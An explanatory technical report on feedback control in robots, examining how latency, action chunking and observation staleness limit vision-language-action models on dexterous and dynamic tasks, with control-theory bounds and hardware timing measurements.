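# Closed-Loop Feedback in Robot Control and the Limits of Foundation Models in Dexterous and Dynamic Tasks

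## What is closed-loop control, and what do robot foundation models do?

Closed-loop control, or feedback control, repeatedly measures the result of a machine's actions and uses those measurements to adjust the next command. Open-loop control carries out planned commands without using new measurements. A boiler on a timer is open loop because it heats for an hour whether the house is cold or already warm. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the boiler on and off according to the room's temperature. Robots that handle things, walk or drive depend on closed loops because their plans are never quite right and their surroundings change.

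Robot foundation models, a recent addition to robot control, are large neural networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many robot tasks. The most common kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. These models are slow by the standards of feedback control, and much of the debate about what they can do centers on their speed.

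Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a mug. A camera photographs the table, and a program locates the mug and plans a one-second path to it. 0.4 seconds into the movement, someone knocks the mug five centimetres to the left. Under open-loop control, the arm still follows the planned path to the end, and its fingers close where the mug used to be.

Under closed-loop control, the camera takes a new picture every twentieth of a second, and the program measures the gap between hand and mug each time. The first picture after the nudge shows a larger gap, the next command steers the hand left, and the hand reaches the mug, perhaps a little late. The original plan could have been rough, since the program uses each new measurement to correct earlier errors. But every correction is delayed. If a picture takes a tenth of a second to turn into a command, the hand is always heading for where the mug was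 a tenth of a second earlier. This is harmless once the mug has stopped, but a mug still sliding at 20 centimetres a second will have moved two centimetres further.

### Latency, control rate and staleness

Latency is the time from a sensor reading to the first action based on it. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) splits the delay of a remotely computed action into sensing, encoding the data, sending it, computing, sending the command back, decoding it and getting the motor moving. Latency also includes time spent in queues, so a model that runs in 5 milliseconds can still produce a useless command if its input image has waited 100 milliseconds.

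The control rate is the number of commands the robot receives per second. It can differ greatly from reaction speed because most current models produce an action chunk, a sequence of future actions from a single run. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey that compares robot designs with the nervous system, puts a typical chunk at half a second to two seconds of movement, at 10 to 50 commands a second. The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before it switches to a newer chunk.

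Observation staleness is the average age of the observation on which the robot's current action is based. The control rate does not show this age. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average staleness as (H − 1)/2 + L actions, where H is the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk and L is the latency, measured in actions.

Suppose the arm receives 50 commands a second, one every 20 milliseconds. The model takes 100 milliseconds to run, so L is 5, and the robot carries out half a second of each chunk, so H is 25. The first action of a chunk is then based on an image 100 milliseconds old, and the last on an image 580 milliseconds old. The average staleness is 12 + 5 = 17 actions, or 340 milliseconds. If someone nudges the mug just after the camera takes its picture, the robot smoothly carries out 25 commands aimed at where the mug used to be. If the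 robot also pauses while the model computes, the first corrected command comes 0.7 seconds after the nudge. Doubling the control rate to 100 commands a second, with the same half-second of movement, would not help, because the average staleness would be 345 milliseconds.

### Loops inside loops

The arm does get much faster feedback than this, but not about the mug. A robot normally runs several control loops at once, one inside another, and each loop's output is the target for the next, faster loop.

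The innermost loop runs in the motor's electronics. It measures the current through the motor, which sets how hard the motor turns, and adjusts the voltage. This happens 10,000 times a second in the robot hand of *OPENGRASP-LITE Version 1.0* (2024) and 15,000 times a second in *Tripody* (2026), a design for a construction robot. A second loop around it corrects the motor's speed 1,000 times a second in the hand and 5,000 times a second in the construction robot.

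Joint position comes next. In the experiments of *Tune to Learn* (2026), a Franka research arm recomputes the torque at each joint 1,000 times a second by this rule, plus a feed-forward term that does not depend on the error:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) − damping × joint speed

In a simple form of feedback control, the motor pulls the joint back harder the further it is from its target, and a damping term keeps it from overshooting.

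In a learned system, the policy is the rule or network that maps observations to actions. It sits above the joints and chooses the target angles that make the whole arm move as the task requires. Learned policies usually run at 10 to 50 hertz (times a second), while an arm's dynamics require feedback at 500 to 1,000 hertz. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason policies send target positions or velocities and rarely torques. Legged robots follow the same pattern. For example, the humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) has a whole-body policy at 50 hertz above a 500-hertz low-level interface.

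Vision is slower still, at least when a large model processes the images. Zhang and Deng put one run of a VLA at 50 to 300 milliseconds, or about 3 to 20 runs a second. Some designs therefore split the work. In Figure's *Helix*, a system for humanoid robots, a vision-language model runs at 7 to 9 hertz and a smaller network converts its output into arm and hand movements at 200 hertz. Its successor, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a layer below both that handles balance and contact at 1,000 hertz.

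Task planning, the choice of what to do next, is the outermost loop, and its speed varies the most. Some robots get their plan from the same 7-to-10-hertz model that interprets the scene. Others use a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to write a program for the robot to run. Zhang and Deng report that each call to the language model takes tens of seconds.

In the nudged-mug example, the joint loop corrects the arm a thousand times a second, but none of those corrections account for the mug, because no sensor in that loop measures it. The loop is closed around the joint angles but open with respect to the mug and everything else on the table. If the hand runs into the mug on the way, the joint loop detects only that the angles are wrong and pushes harder. Asking whether a robot is closed loop is therefore of little use without also asking what the loop measures and how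 old the measurement is. *Physical AI* similarly warns designers that a precise estimate of the state a moment ago can be less useful than a rough estimate of the current state.

### How a vision-language-action model turns images into movement

Early learned policies mostly acquired one skill on one set-up, and changing the camera or object could mean retraining. A foundation model is meant to be a useful starting point for many tasks. In a VLA, that generality comes largely from the backbone, a vision-language model trained on billions of captioned web images. This training lets a robot act on an instruction such as "pick up something you could use as a hammer" even if nobody has recorded a robot doing so.

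Most VLAs have three main parts. A vision encoder converts each camera image into a few hundred numerical tokens. The backbone, which typically has 2 to 7 billion parameters in openly available models, processes those tokens together with the instruction. An action module then uses the result, and usually the robot's current joint positions, to produce a chunk of actions. The action module is often much smaller than the backbone. In π0 (pi-zero), an influential model from the company Physical Intelligence, it has 300 million parameters, while the backbone has 3 billion.

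Early VLAs wrote each action as a string of tokens, one after another, much as a chatbot writes words. That is slow for long chunks, and many newer models denoise the whole chunk at once. The usual method, flow matching, works like this. Take one recorded chunk, say 25 commands for an arm with seven joints, which makes a list of 175 numbers. Mix it with random noise:

mixture = t × recorded chunk + (1 − t) × noise, with t between 0 and 1

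During training, the action module learns to output the recorded chunk minus the noise, given the mixture, t and the backbone's features. When the robot is working, there is no recorded chunk, so the module starts from pure noise at t = 0. Over a few steps, it repeatedly computes a direction and moves the numbers that way, until t reaches 1 and they form a usable movement.

Denoising is useful because people do the same task in different ways. Some pick up a mug by the handle and others by the rim. A network that outputs a single best guess tends to output a grasp between the two, where there is nothing to hold, while a denoising network produces one grasp or the other.

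The backbone runs once for each new observation, and the action module reuses its features at every denoising step. This saves a lot of computing, but the action module can't start until the backbone finishes. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that in essentially all VLAs of this type, the backbone processes the full observation again every time the robot replans, so the slow backbone limits how often the robot can replan.

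Training is mostly imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce recorded expert actions. The recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer stores the images, joint positions and commands. RT-1, an early model, learned from about 130,000 such episodes on 13 robots. Open X-Embodiment later pooled 60 datasets from 22 types of robot into more than a million episodes, and π0 used roughly 10,000 hours of recordings. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model on tens to hundreds of demonstrations from the robot that will do the work. According to its web page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, a VLA that runs on the robot itself to avoid network delay, needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a completely new robot. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

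In imitation learning, the training score depends on how closely the network's output matches the recorded commands. The score is the same whether the network takes 5 milliseconds or 500 to compute that output, because the recorded scene stays fixed in the meantime. When the robot is operating, the mug on the table can move during that delay.

### Dexterous tasks, dynamic tasks and the claim at issue

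A dexterous task, such as screwing a cap onto a bottle or pushing a plug into a tight socket, needs fine control of contact, force and finger position. Both examples depend on forces that a camera cannot measure, and the hand often blocks the camera's view at the moment of contact. In a dynamic task, objects, other agents or the robot's own balance keep changing while the robot computes its next move. Catching a ball and picking parts off a moving conveyor are standard examples. Some tasks are both, such as catching an egg without breaking it.

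Dropping a packet into a wide, stationary basket is neither dexterous nor dynamic. The arm can pause for a second halfway, take another picture and carry on, and a few centimetres of error don't matter. A robot could do this well even with badly outdated camera images, so we learn little about its use of feedback from its success on such tasks.

This report examines the claim that robot foundation models fall short on dexterous and dynamic tasks mainly because of feedback: they run slowly, they commit the robot to bursts of movement that new images can't alter, and most have no touch input. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) states that "capability and reactivity are in direct conflict" when a vision-language-action model (VLA) runs as a single block, because a larger, more capable network takes longer to run and the robot then acts on an older observation. The company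 Figure describes a similar trade-off between vision-language backbones, which are general but slow, and small visual policies, which are fast but narrow.

The same failures could have causes other than feedback, such as too few demonstrations, poor hands, weak generalisation to new objects and rooms, or general unreliability that would spoil slow tasks as well. Engineers can distinguish feedback from these causes by reducing the delay. If delay is the cause, the same model should then do much better with a moving mug and hardly any better with a stationary one. In a simulator, they can test the extreme case by freezing the world while the model computes and supplying a new image before every action. If the robot still misses the moving mug, delay was not the main problem. To test the hands, a person can control the same robot remotely, with the same cameras and gripper. If the person cannot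 get the plug into the socket either, the fault probably lies in the hardware or the sensors rather than the model.

Evidence about which parts of a control system must be fast would also matter. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) argues that the widespread assumption among engineers that force control needs high update rates conflates two loops. The inner torque loop has to be fast, but the policy above it only needs to follow the slower changes in force that the task requires. If that holds generally, a fairly slow model on top of fast inner loops could do delicate work, and the claim about touch would have to be more about which signals reach the robot than about how quickly the large model runs. The conflict between size and speed can be challenged in a similar way, because it applies to a model that runs as one block. If engineers can take the large network off the path between sensing and acting without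 losing what it contributes, the limit applies to a particular way of building these systems rather than to foundation models in general.

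## How fast does a feedback loop have to be?

A feedback loop has to be fast compared with the errors it corrects. If an error stays the same size while the controller computes, a late correction only slows the task. But if the error grows by itself, a correction sized for the old error is too small when it arrives. Beyond a certain delay, which control engineers can calculate, no controller setting works.

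Take a quantity x that a controller should hold at zero and that changes according to

x′ = a x + u

Here x′ is the speed at which x changes, u is the controller's push and a is the growth rate. With a = 2 per second and no push, x doubles about every 0.35 seconds. The simplest controller pushes back in proportion to the last measurement, so u is −k times the value x had τ seconds ago, where k is the gain and τ is the latency.

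With no latency, any gain above a keeps x under control. Latency adds an upper limit, because the controller keeps pushing for τ seconds after x has returned to zero. This makes x overshoot, the next push is late too, and if the gain is too high, each swing is bigger than the last. For a = 2, the usable gains are 2 to 14.5 at a latency of 0.1 seconds, 2 to 5.1 at 0.25 seconds, and 2 to 2.8 at 0.4 seconds. At 0.5 seconds, no gain works.

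The closing of the range follows from one equation. At its upper end, x swings back and forth at some frequency ω without growing or shrinking. Such a swing satisfies the equation for x only if tan(ωτ) = ω/a, with ωτ between 0 and 90 degrees. Between those angles the tangent is always larger than the angle itself in radians, so ω/a must be larger than ωτ, which means

aτ < 1

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) also proves that proportional feedback fails at any gain once the latency reaches 1/a.

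### The balanced stick

A stick balanced on a hand is the standard example of a growing error. In the ideal version, all the mass sits at height l above the hand, and a small lean grows at the rate a = √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity. The rate is 3.1 per second for a one-metre stick and 9.9 per second for a ten-centimetre stick, so short sticks fall faster and are harder to balance.

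A falling stick has momentum, so a controller that responds only to the lean will always overshoot. It must also respond to how fast the lean is changing. With both signals, each delayed by τ, the stick can be stable only if aτ is less than √2, or equivalently if

l > gτ²/2

The minimum stick height grows with the square of the latency, so doubling the latency quadruples it. The minimum is about 5 cm at 100 milliseconds, 31 cm at 250 and 1.2 m at 500.

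*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the minimum length of a uniform rod as ¾gτ². This is equivalent to ½gτ² for a point mass, because a uniform rod falls like a point mass at two thirds of its length.

They also tested the square law on 27 people, who balanced a simulated stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse. The participants' reaction delay averaged 270 milliseconds in this task, and the equipment added 122. The experimenters then inserted up to 300 milliseconds of extra delay in steps of 50, and at each step looked for the shortest stick that each participant could balance for 20 seconds. The theoretical minimum is about 1.1 m with no inserted delay and 3.5 m with the full 300 milliseconds. Every participant needed a longer stick than that, but for 21 of the 27 a curve in τ² fitted the results well. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the extra length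 to human imprecision. At the theoretical minimum, only one exact pair of gains works, and a person who misjudges the gain on the lean by 10% needs a stick about 2.4 times as long.

Engineers therefore stay well away from the limit. *Frequency Domain Design*, a chapter in Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, gives the rule of thumb that aτ should be below 0.3 to leave an adequate safety margin. For the stick, this is much stricter than the limit of √2.

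| Latency | Shortest point-mass stick in theory | Shortest uniform stick in theory | Shortest point-mass stick with aτ < 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1.2 cm | 1.8 cm | 27 cm |
| 100 ms | 4.9 cm | 7.4 cm | 1.1 m |
| 250 ms | 31 cm | 46 cm | 6.8 m |
| 500 ms | 1.2 m | 1.8 m | 27 m |

The last column is a design rule, not a physical limit. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023), people balanced a 90 cm stick on a sliding cart with a reaction delay of roughly 230 milliseconds. That makes aτ about 0.95, which people can manage, though the stick wobbles constantly. The arm with half-second chunks in the previous section acts on images that are 340 milliseconds old on average. Even if that age were constant, a robot with this delay could not balance a point mass lower than about 57 cm.

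Better feedback raises the limit, but not by much. Middleton and Miller (2007) showed in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that, for a system with a single growing error, one linear controller with fixed settings cannot tolerate an unknown delay longer than 2/a if it must also work at every shorter delay. They add that a controller that gets close to this limit is fragile in other ways and is not a practical design.

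Nagy and colleagues note that switching a controller on and off enlarges the range of workable gains. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* starts from the observation that people balancing a stick alternate between near stillness and bursts of correction. Pausing can help because some motions carry a leaning stick back towards upright without a push, and a late push would disrupt them.

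### Predicting through the delay

A controller with a known latency of τ seconds can respond to an estimate of the stick's current state. It calculates this estimate from the state τ seconds ago, the commands it has sent since, and a model of how sticks fall. If the model is perfect, the delay no longer affects the feedback, and the minimum height disappears. Prediction also helps with the sliding mug of the previous section, since the hand can aim ahead of it, and with a ball in free flight, which is useful to a table tennis robot such as Ace.

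A controller can predict only the effects that its model includes. If someone bumps the stick just after the last measurement, neither the measurement nor the command record reflects the bump, and the resulting error grows by a factor of e^(aτ) in the τ seconds before any controller can respond. For a 30 cm stick, the factor is about 1.8 at 100 milliseconds, 4.2 at 250 and 17 at 500. This limit applies to any controller, because even a larger or better-trained network can't respond to a bump that no sensor has registered yet.

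The growth matters because motors can accelerate the hand only so fast. If the hand's sideways acceleration is limited to 5 metres per second squared, it can bring a stick that starts at rest back upright from a lean of up to roughly 29 degrees, provided it reacts at once. For the 30 cm stick, that limit falls to about 16 degrees at a latency of 100 milliseconds, 7 degrees at 250 and less than 2 degrees at 500.

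The latency built into the model also has to be accurate. *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) shows, for a system like x′ = a x + u, that a predictor built for one delay works only when the true delay lies in a band around it. With an assumed delay of 1/a and a gain of 2a, the paper's equation gives a band of about 20% on either side. Prediction therefore works well when latency is long but steady, and less well when it fluctuates.

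It isn't clear how much people rely on prediction. Nagy and colleagues compared 31 people's balancing on the track with simulations of prediction and of plain delayed feedback. Delayed feedback matched the movements better, even for the six participants who had practised for many days. An earlier study had found that experts do predict when they balance a stick on a fingertip. Nagy and colleagues favour the explanation that people turn to prediction when they can't sense the stick's movement well. On a fingertip it is hard to see the stick lean towards or away from the face, while on the track it moves only sideways.

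The same limit applies to measurement errors as to bumps. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that the worst-case amplification of sensor noise is at least e^(aτ). The sensor's placement can matter more than its delay, because the stick can lean while a low point on it stays almost still. For a one-metre stick and a delay of 0.3 seconds, their formula gives a minimum amplification of about 2.6 when the person watches the top and about 15 when the person sees only the middle.

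### Bode's integral

Even with no bumps and a perfect latency estimate, feedback can't reduce every error at once. The American engineer Hendrik Bode found the reason in the 1940s. Engineers describe a loop by its sensitivity S, the size of an error with feedback divided by its size without. S depends on how rapidly the error fluctuates. An S of 0.1 means the loop removes 90% of the error at that frequency, and an S of 2 means feedback doubles it. Bode's result is that

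∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates)

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω, and any linear loop obeys it so long as its response fades fast enough at high frequencies.

If nothing in the system grows by itself, the right-hand side is zero. Halving the errors over one band of frequencies then means doubling them over another band of the same width, or increasing them slightly over a wider one. If something grows by itself, the right-hand side is positive and feedback increases errors more than it reduces them by this measure, but the system would be unstable without it.

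In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture on control systems that can kill people, Gunter Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt". He compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt from one frequency to another but can't get rid of it. He thinks modern design software hides this limit without removing it: "This applies to every controller, no matter how it was designed."

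Stein argues that a designer can't make the dirt harmless by spreading it thinly over the infinite range of high frequencies. That would work only if the hardware behaved exactly as predicted at all those frequencies, and real hardware doesn't. Above some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, parts flex, motors lag and computers sample too slowly, so all the dirt has to fit below it. For a person balancing a stick, he puts the available bandwidth at about 2 hertz. Spreading the dirt evenly below that frequency gives a sensitivity of 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30 cm stick and 12 for a 10 cm stick. Stein says this is why people have trouble balancing short sticks.

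Stein's example is the X-29, an experimental aeroplane with forward-swept wings. At low speeds, uncorrected errors in its pitch grew at a rate of up to 6 per second, about as fast as a 30 cm stick falls. The flexing of its fuselage and the 80-hertz sampling of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, or 6 hertz. To keep errors small at frequencies up to 3 radians per second, any controller had to amplify them by at least 1.75 at some higher frequency. This left a stability margin of about 35 degrees, but the military standard required 45. Several teams using the best design software of their time failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aeroplane flew under a relaxed specification. Stein concludes that the available bandwidth in later designs should be at least ten times the growth rate.

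That rule can be applied to a large robot model. Stein estimates that computers sampling 80 times a second can faithfully handle signals up to 30 or 40 radians per second. By the same ratio, a vision-language-action model that runs 20 times a second, the top of Zhang and Deng's range, can handle about 7 to 10 radians per second. The factor-of-ten rule then implies that it can comfortably control errors that take at least 0.7 to 0.9 seconds to double. At 3 runs a second, the errors must take around 5 seconds or more to double. These figures are rough, and they ignore latency, which makes the required doubling times longer. They also apply only to errors that no faster part of the control system can measure.

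The limits on linear controllers probably also apply to neural network policies when a system is close to its balance point, since mathematicians have proved similar bounds for nonlinear controllers of linear systems. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* They trained controllers to balance a one-metre pole on a simulated cart from camera images, and hid more and more of the top of the pole, which raises the theoretical minimum for noise amplification. One family of controllers used reinforcement learning, and the other applied a classical method to a model fitted to data.

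Both got worse in the way the theory predicts. Given the exact position of the highest visible point, the reinforcement-learning controller succeeded every time with up to 20% of the pole hidden and never with 30% hidden. When it had to estimate that position from ordinary colour images, it succeeded 58% of the time with the whole pole in view and 1% of the time with a tenth of it hidden. The errors in its position estimates were only about 0.25% of the range. The experiment varied how much of the pole was visible, not the latency, and it covers one simple simulated system, so it supports the claim about delay only indirectly. It does show a learned controller failing under conditions where a calculation that doesn't involve learning predicts that control gets hard.

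### When a slow loop is enough

In much of what robots do, errors don't compound. Middleton and Miller also showed that a system can tolerate any delay, given a gentle enough controller, if it neither diverges exponentially nor oscillates forever when left alone. A mug on a table meets this condition, and so does a mug sliding at constant speed, because its position drifts at a steady rate. With a latency of half a second, an arm can still reach a stationary mug by using a low gain, but it will take longer.

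Latency limits how quick a change the robot can follow in these tasks. By approximating the delay, the textbook arrives at a guideline that feedback with a delay of τ is useful only up to about 1.2/τ radians per second. That is about 1.9 hertz for a delay of 100 milliseconds, 0.8 hertz for 250 and 0.4 hertz for 500. If someone pushes the mug back and forth once a second, a controller with a latency of 250 milliseconds can't track it by feedback alone and may make the error larger.

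Even when errors grow, a large model doesn't always have to be fast, provided that a faster loop can measure and correct them. Åström and Murray give the example of a small jet-propelled aircraft that moves sideways by rolling and has to hold its sideways position. Controlling position directly is very hard, so they also measure the roll angle and close a loop around it at 10 radians per second. The position controller can then run at 1 radian per second and ignore the roll dynamics almost entirely. Similarly, when a humanoid with its mass centred 0.9 m above the ground starts to topple, its tilt grows at a rate of about 3.3 per second, so the 0.3 rule allows a latency of about 90 milliseconds. That would be hard to achieve with a large model, but a small balance controller that uses joint and tilt sensors can do it easily.

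Leong and Doyle suggest a test. If you hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand blurs, but if you hold your hand still and shake your head equally fast, the hand stays sharp. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases. To follow a moving hand, the eyes rely on vision, which is slow, but when the head moves, a reflex from the balance organs in the inner ear steers them with hardly any delay. Human touch reflexes also avoid the delay of vision.

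The fastest correction comes from *compliance*, the way a spring or a soft fingertip gives under force, and it needs no computation. Suppose a gripper moving down at 5 centimetres a second hits a table, and its controller takes 100 milliseconds to react. The gripper travels another 5 millimetres. If the gripper and arm together have a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the force reaches 50 newtons before the controller responds. With a spring of 500 newtons per metre in the wrist, the force reaches only about 2.5 newtons in the same time, too little to break anything.

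Mechanics can also slow a fall. *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance* models a standing person whose nerves respond with a delay. Stiff ankles act as springs that hold the body up, so a disturbance grows less before the nerves respond. If the springs carry three quarters of the toppling torque, the growth rate halves and the longest workable delay doubles. Muscle damping also improves balance in the model. When the ankles are stiffer, the nervous system has to respond less strongly to avoid overcorrecting.

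Mechanical correction has to be matched to the task in advance, because whether a hand should be soft or an ankle stiff depends on which error is growing. A spring responds only to its own displacement, whatever the goal is. A compliant wrist will let a plug that is a millimetre off slide into its socket if the edges are shaped to guide it. If the plug is a centimetre off, the wrist presses it gently against the wall until a sensor and a controller detect the error.

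## When does a vision-language-action model act without looking?

A robot controlled by a VLA observes the scene only when its cameras capture images for a new run of the model. It acts on those images until the next chunk of actions takes over, even if the scene has changed. It is also hard to tell from the images whether an object is moving, because a photograph of a sliding mug looks much like one of a mug at rest.

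### One cycle on a clock

In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed the stages of a control cycle on a two-armed robot that folds clothes. The robot runs π0.5, the successor to π0, on an RTX 4090 D, a desktop graphics card. To measure the delays outside the model, they made an arm sway in front of a screen showing the computer's clock, while a camera filmed the screen and a marker on the hand. They then compared the timing of the sway in the commands, the filmed marker and the joint readings to find how far each lagged.

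The camera's timestamp is 18 milliseconds later than the moment it captures the scene. The image reaches the computer 51 milliseconds after capture. The model then takes 62 milliseconds, so the action chunk is ready at 112 milliseconds, and the arm follows the first command at about 127. The model accounts for slightly less than half of this delay, and 66 milliseconds would remain even if it ran instantly.

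The total delay is higher because these figures leave out other delays in Wu and colleagues' equation, such as network transfer and queueing. If the robot accepts a command every 50 milliseconds, a chunk that arrives just after one of those times waits almost 50 milliseconds for the next.

Other robots are slower. In *Realtime-VLA V2*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured delays on a robot with a light arm. The image took 88 milliseconds to reach the computer, and the arm took another 150 to move after a command, for a total of 238 milliseconds, not counting the time the model takes to run. Most of the arm's lag comes from the joint rule in the first section. A joint moves only while the target is ahead of it, so it always trails, and lower stiffness makes the lag longer. On this robot, a faster model would remove only a small part of the delay.

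Joint readings are also delayed, by 26 milliseconds on the first robot and 50 on the second. On the first robot, each image is about 24 milliseconds older than the joint angles that arrive with it. If the hand is moving at half a metre per second, the two inputs place it at points 1.2 cm apart. Yang and colleagues correct for this by pairing each image with an older joint reading.

The model's own share of the delay also has several stages. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of π0.5, with its optional optimisations switched off, took about 400 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Thor, an Nvidia computer for robots. Preparing the inputs took 3 milliseconds, encoding the images 163, the language model's pass over images and instruction 69, and denoising 168. The arm can't start early on the first command, because each denoising step adjusts the whole chunk of commands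 together. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this wasteful in *FASTER*, because in their tests the first few commands settled after a few steps, while the later ones needed more.

### How long a run takes on different hardware

Much faster runs are possible. Wen and colleagues compare four ways of running π0.5 with FlashRT, a program that merges many small graphics-card operations into fewer large ones. They assume values for the network delays, and the last column here adds the 66 milliseconds that Wu and colleagues measured for the camera and arm.

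| Where the model runs | Model | Network (assumed) | Latency | With camera and arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor on the robot | 72.8 ms | none | 72.8 ms | 139 ms |
| RTX 4090 nearby, over WiFi 7 | 32.8 ms | 5 ms | 37.8 ms | 104 ms |
| H100 data-centre chip, over 5G | 17.9 ms | 25 ms | 42.9 ms | 109 ms |
| H100 in a distant data centre | 17.9 ms | 200 ms | 217.9 ms | 284 ms |

The desktop card and the data-centre chip over 5G have almost the same total latency, since the H100 runs the model 15 milliseconds faster but spends 20 milliseconds more on the network. Only the distant data centre is clearly slower than a computer on the robot.

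Software matters as much as the chip. With openpi, Physical Intelligence's published program for its models, π0.5 took 66 milliseconds on the H100 and 61 on the cheaper RTX 4090. On the Jetson, Xu and colleagues cut the time for the same job from 318 milliseconds to 128 by compiling the model, to 73 with FlashRT, and to 44 by also storing the weights in 4 and 8 bits, which slightly changes the robot's commands. Software this fast existed for only two of the 18 models they tested. Without optimisation, runs on the Jetson took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, and nine of the 19 configurations could not produce commands as fast as the robot used them.

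A useful target is to process every camera frame. At 30 frames a second, a model that takes more than 33 milliseconds per run must skip some frames, and an event on a skipped frame is detected one frame later. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached this target with π0 by rewriting the model's graphics-card code. With two camera views, this cut the time for one run on an RTX 4090 from 106.5 milliseconds in plain PyTorch, a standard programming library, to 27.3. They estimate that the card can't run that model in less than about 20.6 milliseconds.

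Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated such limits for many chips from their arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. For π0 with three cameras, the calculated times are 53 milliseconds on the Jetson, 31 on the RTX 4090, 6 on the H100 and 3 on the newer B100. The code by Ma and colleagues reaches 73% to 83% of the calculated speed on the RTX 4090. But on the H100, the measured 17.9 milliseconds for the closely related π0.5 is almost three times the calculated figure, so the calculated times for data-centre chips are probably too low.

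### Does a bigger model have to be slower?

Jiang and colleagues scaled up every part of π0 on paper, keeping the design the same, and found that latency grows roughly in proportion to size. On the Jetson, the original model, with 2.7 billion parameters, can run 19 times a second. A version with 9.1 billion could run 3.9 times a second, and one with 16.7 billion could run 2.1 times.

Among released models, size is a poor predictor of latency. Across the models that Xu and colleagues timed, parameter count explains 9% of the variation in latency on the Jetson and 15% on a comparable AMD computer. GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model with 3.1 billion parameters, takes 119 milliseconds on the Jetson. VLA-0 has 3.8 billion parameters and takes 6.3 seconds, because it writes its commands as 208 tokens of decimal digits and needs a full pass through the language model for each token.

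These findings fit together if a run consists of a fixed part and a repeated part:

run time = fixed part + number of repetitions × time per repetition

For π0.5 on the Jetson without optimisation, the fixed part of inference takes about 259 milliseconds and each denoising step adds 14.7, so ten steps bring the total to about 406. A bigger network increases both the fixed time and the time per repetition. The released models range only from about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, but their repetitions range from one to more than 200, so differences in the number of repetitions obscure most of the effect of model size.

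Reasoning before acting has the same drawback. DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning first, took 2.4 seconds on the Jetson, and 142 milliseconds when Xu and colleagues made it skip the reasoning. They didn't test how much worse the robot performs without it. The conflict between capability and reactivity that *DASH* describes therefore applies to reasoning as well as to model size.

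A more powerful chip can run a bigger model. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a B100 could run an 81-billion-parameter version of π0 9.6 times a second, or about once every 104 milliseconds. But the B100 is a data-centre chip, so the robot would also have to wait for the network. Model size is most limited on robots that must carry their own computer.

### Why models plan in chunks

The arm from the first section needs a command every 20 milliseconds. Of the set-ups in the table, only the H100 could finish a new run for each command, and those commands would still be 43 milliseconds late. A slower model can still supply commands fast enough by producing them in chunks. Without optimisation, π0.5 needs 405 milliseconds per run on the Jetson, but each run produces 50 commands, so each command takes about 8 milliseconds of computing.

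Longer chunks also add little computing time. Jiang and colleagues calculate that raising the chunk from 50 commands to 250 lengthens the whole run by 11% on a B100, while five times as many denoising steps more than double it. During denoising, the chip spends most of its time fetching the network's weights from memory, and it fetches the same weights however many commands it computes.

Action chunks also make the movement smoother. Each run of the model starts from new noise, so one run may choose the mug's handle and the next its rim. A robot that switched plans 20 times a second could hover between the two. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026) warns that rerunning the model indiscriminately can break up the motion in this way.

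The last reason comes from imitation learning. Each new decision can introduce a small error, which can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered. At 20 commands a second, a ten-second task takes 200 decisions if the robot runs the model for every command, 40 if it executes five commands from each chunk, and four if it executes 50.

Developers often have the robot carry out many commands before it takes another picture. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated household tasks in which nothing moves unless the robot moves it. According to Xu and colleagues, the standard LIBERO settings for π0.5 and two other models carry out all 50 commands of each chunk. The simulated arm takes 20 commands a second, so it moves for 2.5 seconds between pictures. GR00T N1.7 carries out 8 of its 16 commands, or 0.4 seconds of movement. These settings cause no problems when objects stay still.

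### How old the picture is

The first section's formula for average staleness, (H − 1)/2 + L, comes from counting control steps from 0, the moment the camera takes its picture. H is the execution horizon and L is the latency.

In synchronous execution, the robot stands still for L steps while the model computes. It carries out the first of H commands when the picture is L steps old and the last when it is L + H − 1 steps old. The formula is the average of these ages, L + (H − 1)/2.

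In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps moving on earlier commands while the model computes. Wen and colleagues distinguish a lazy and a continuous form. In the lazy form, the robot requests a new chunk when it has L commands left, so the new chunk arrives just as the old one runs out. The first L commands of the new chunk are out of date by then, so the robot skips them and carries out the next H. During those H commands, the picture is between L and L + H − 1 steps old. Lazy execution therefore removes the pauses but leaves the average age of the picture the same as before.

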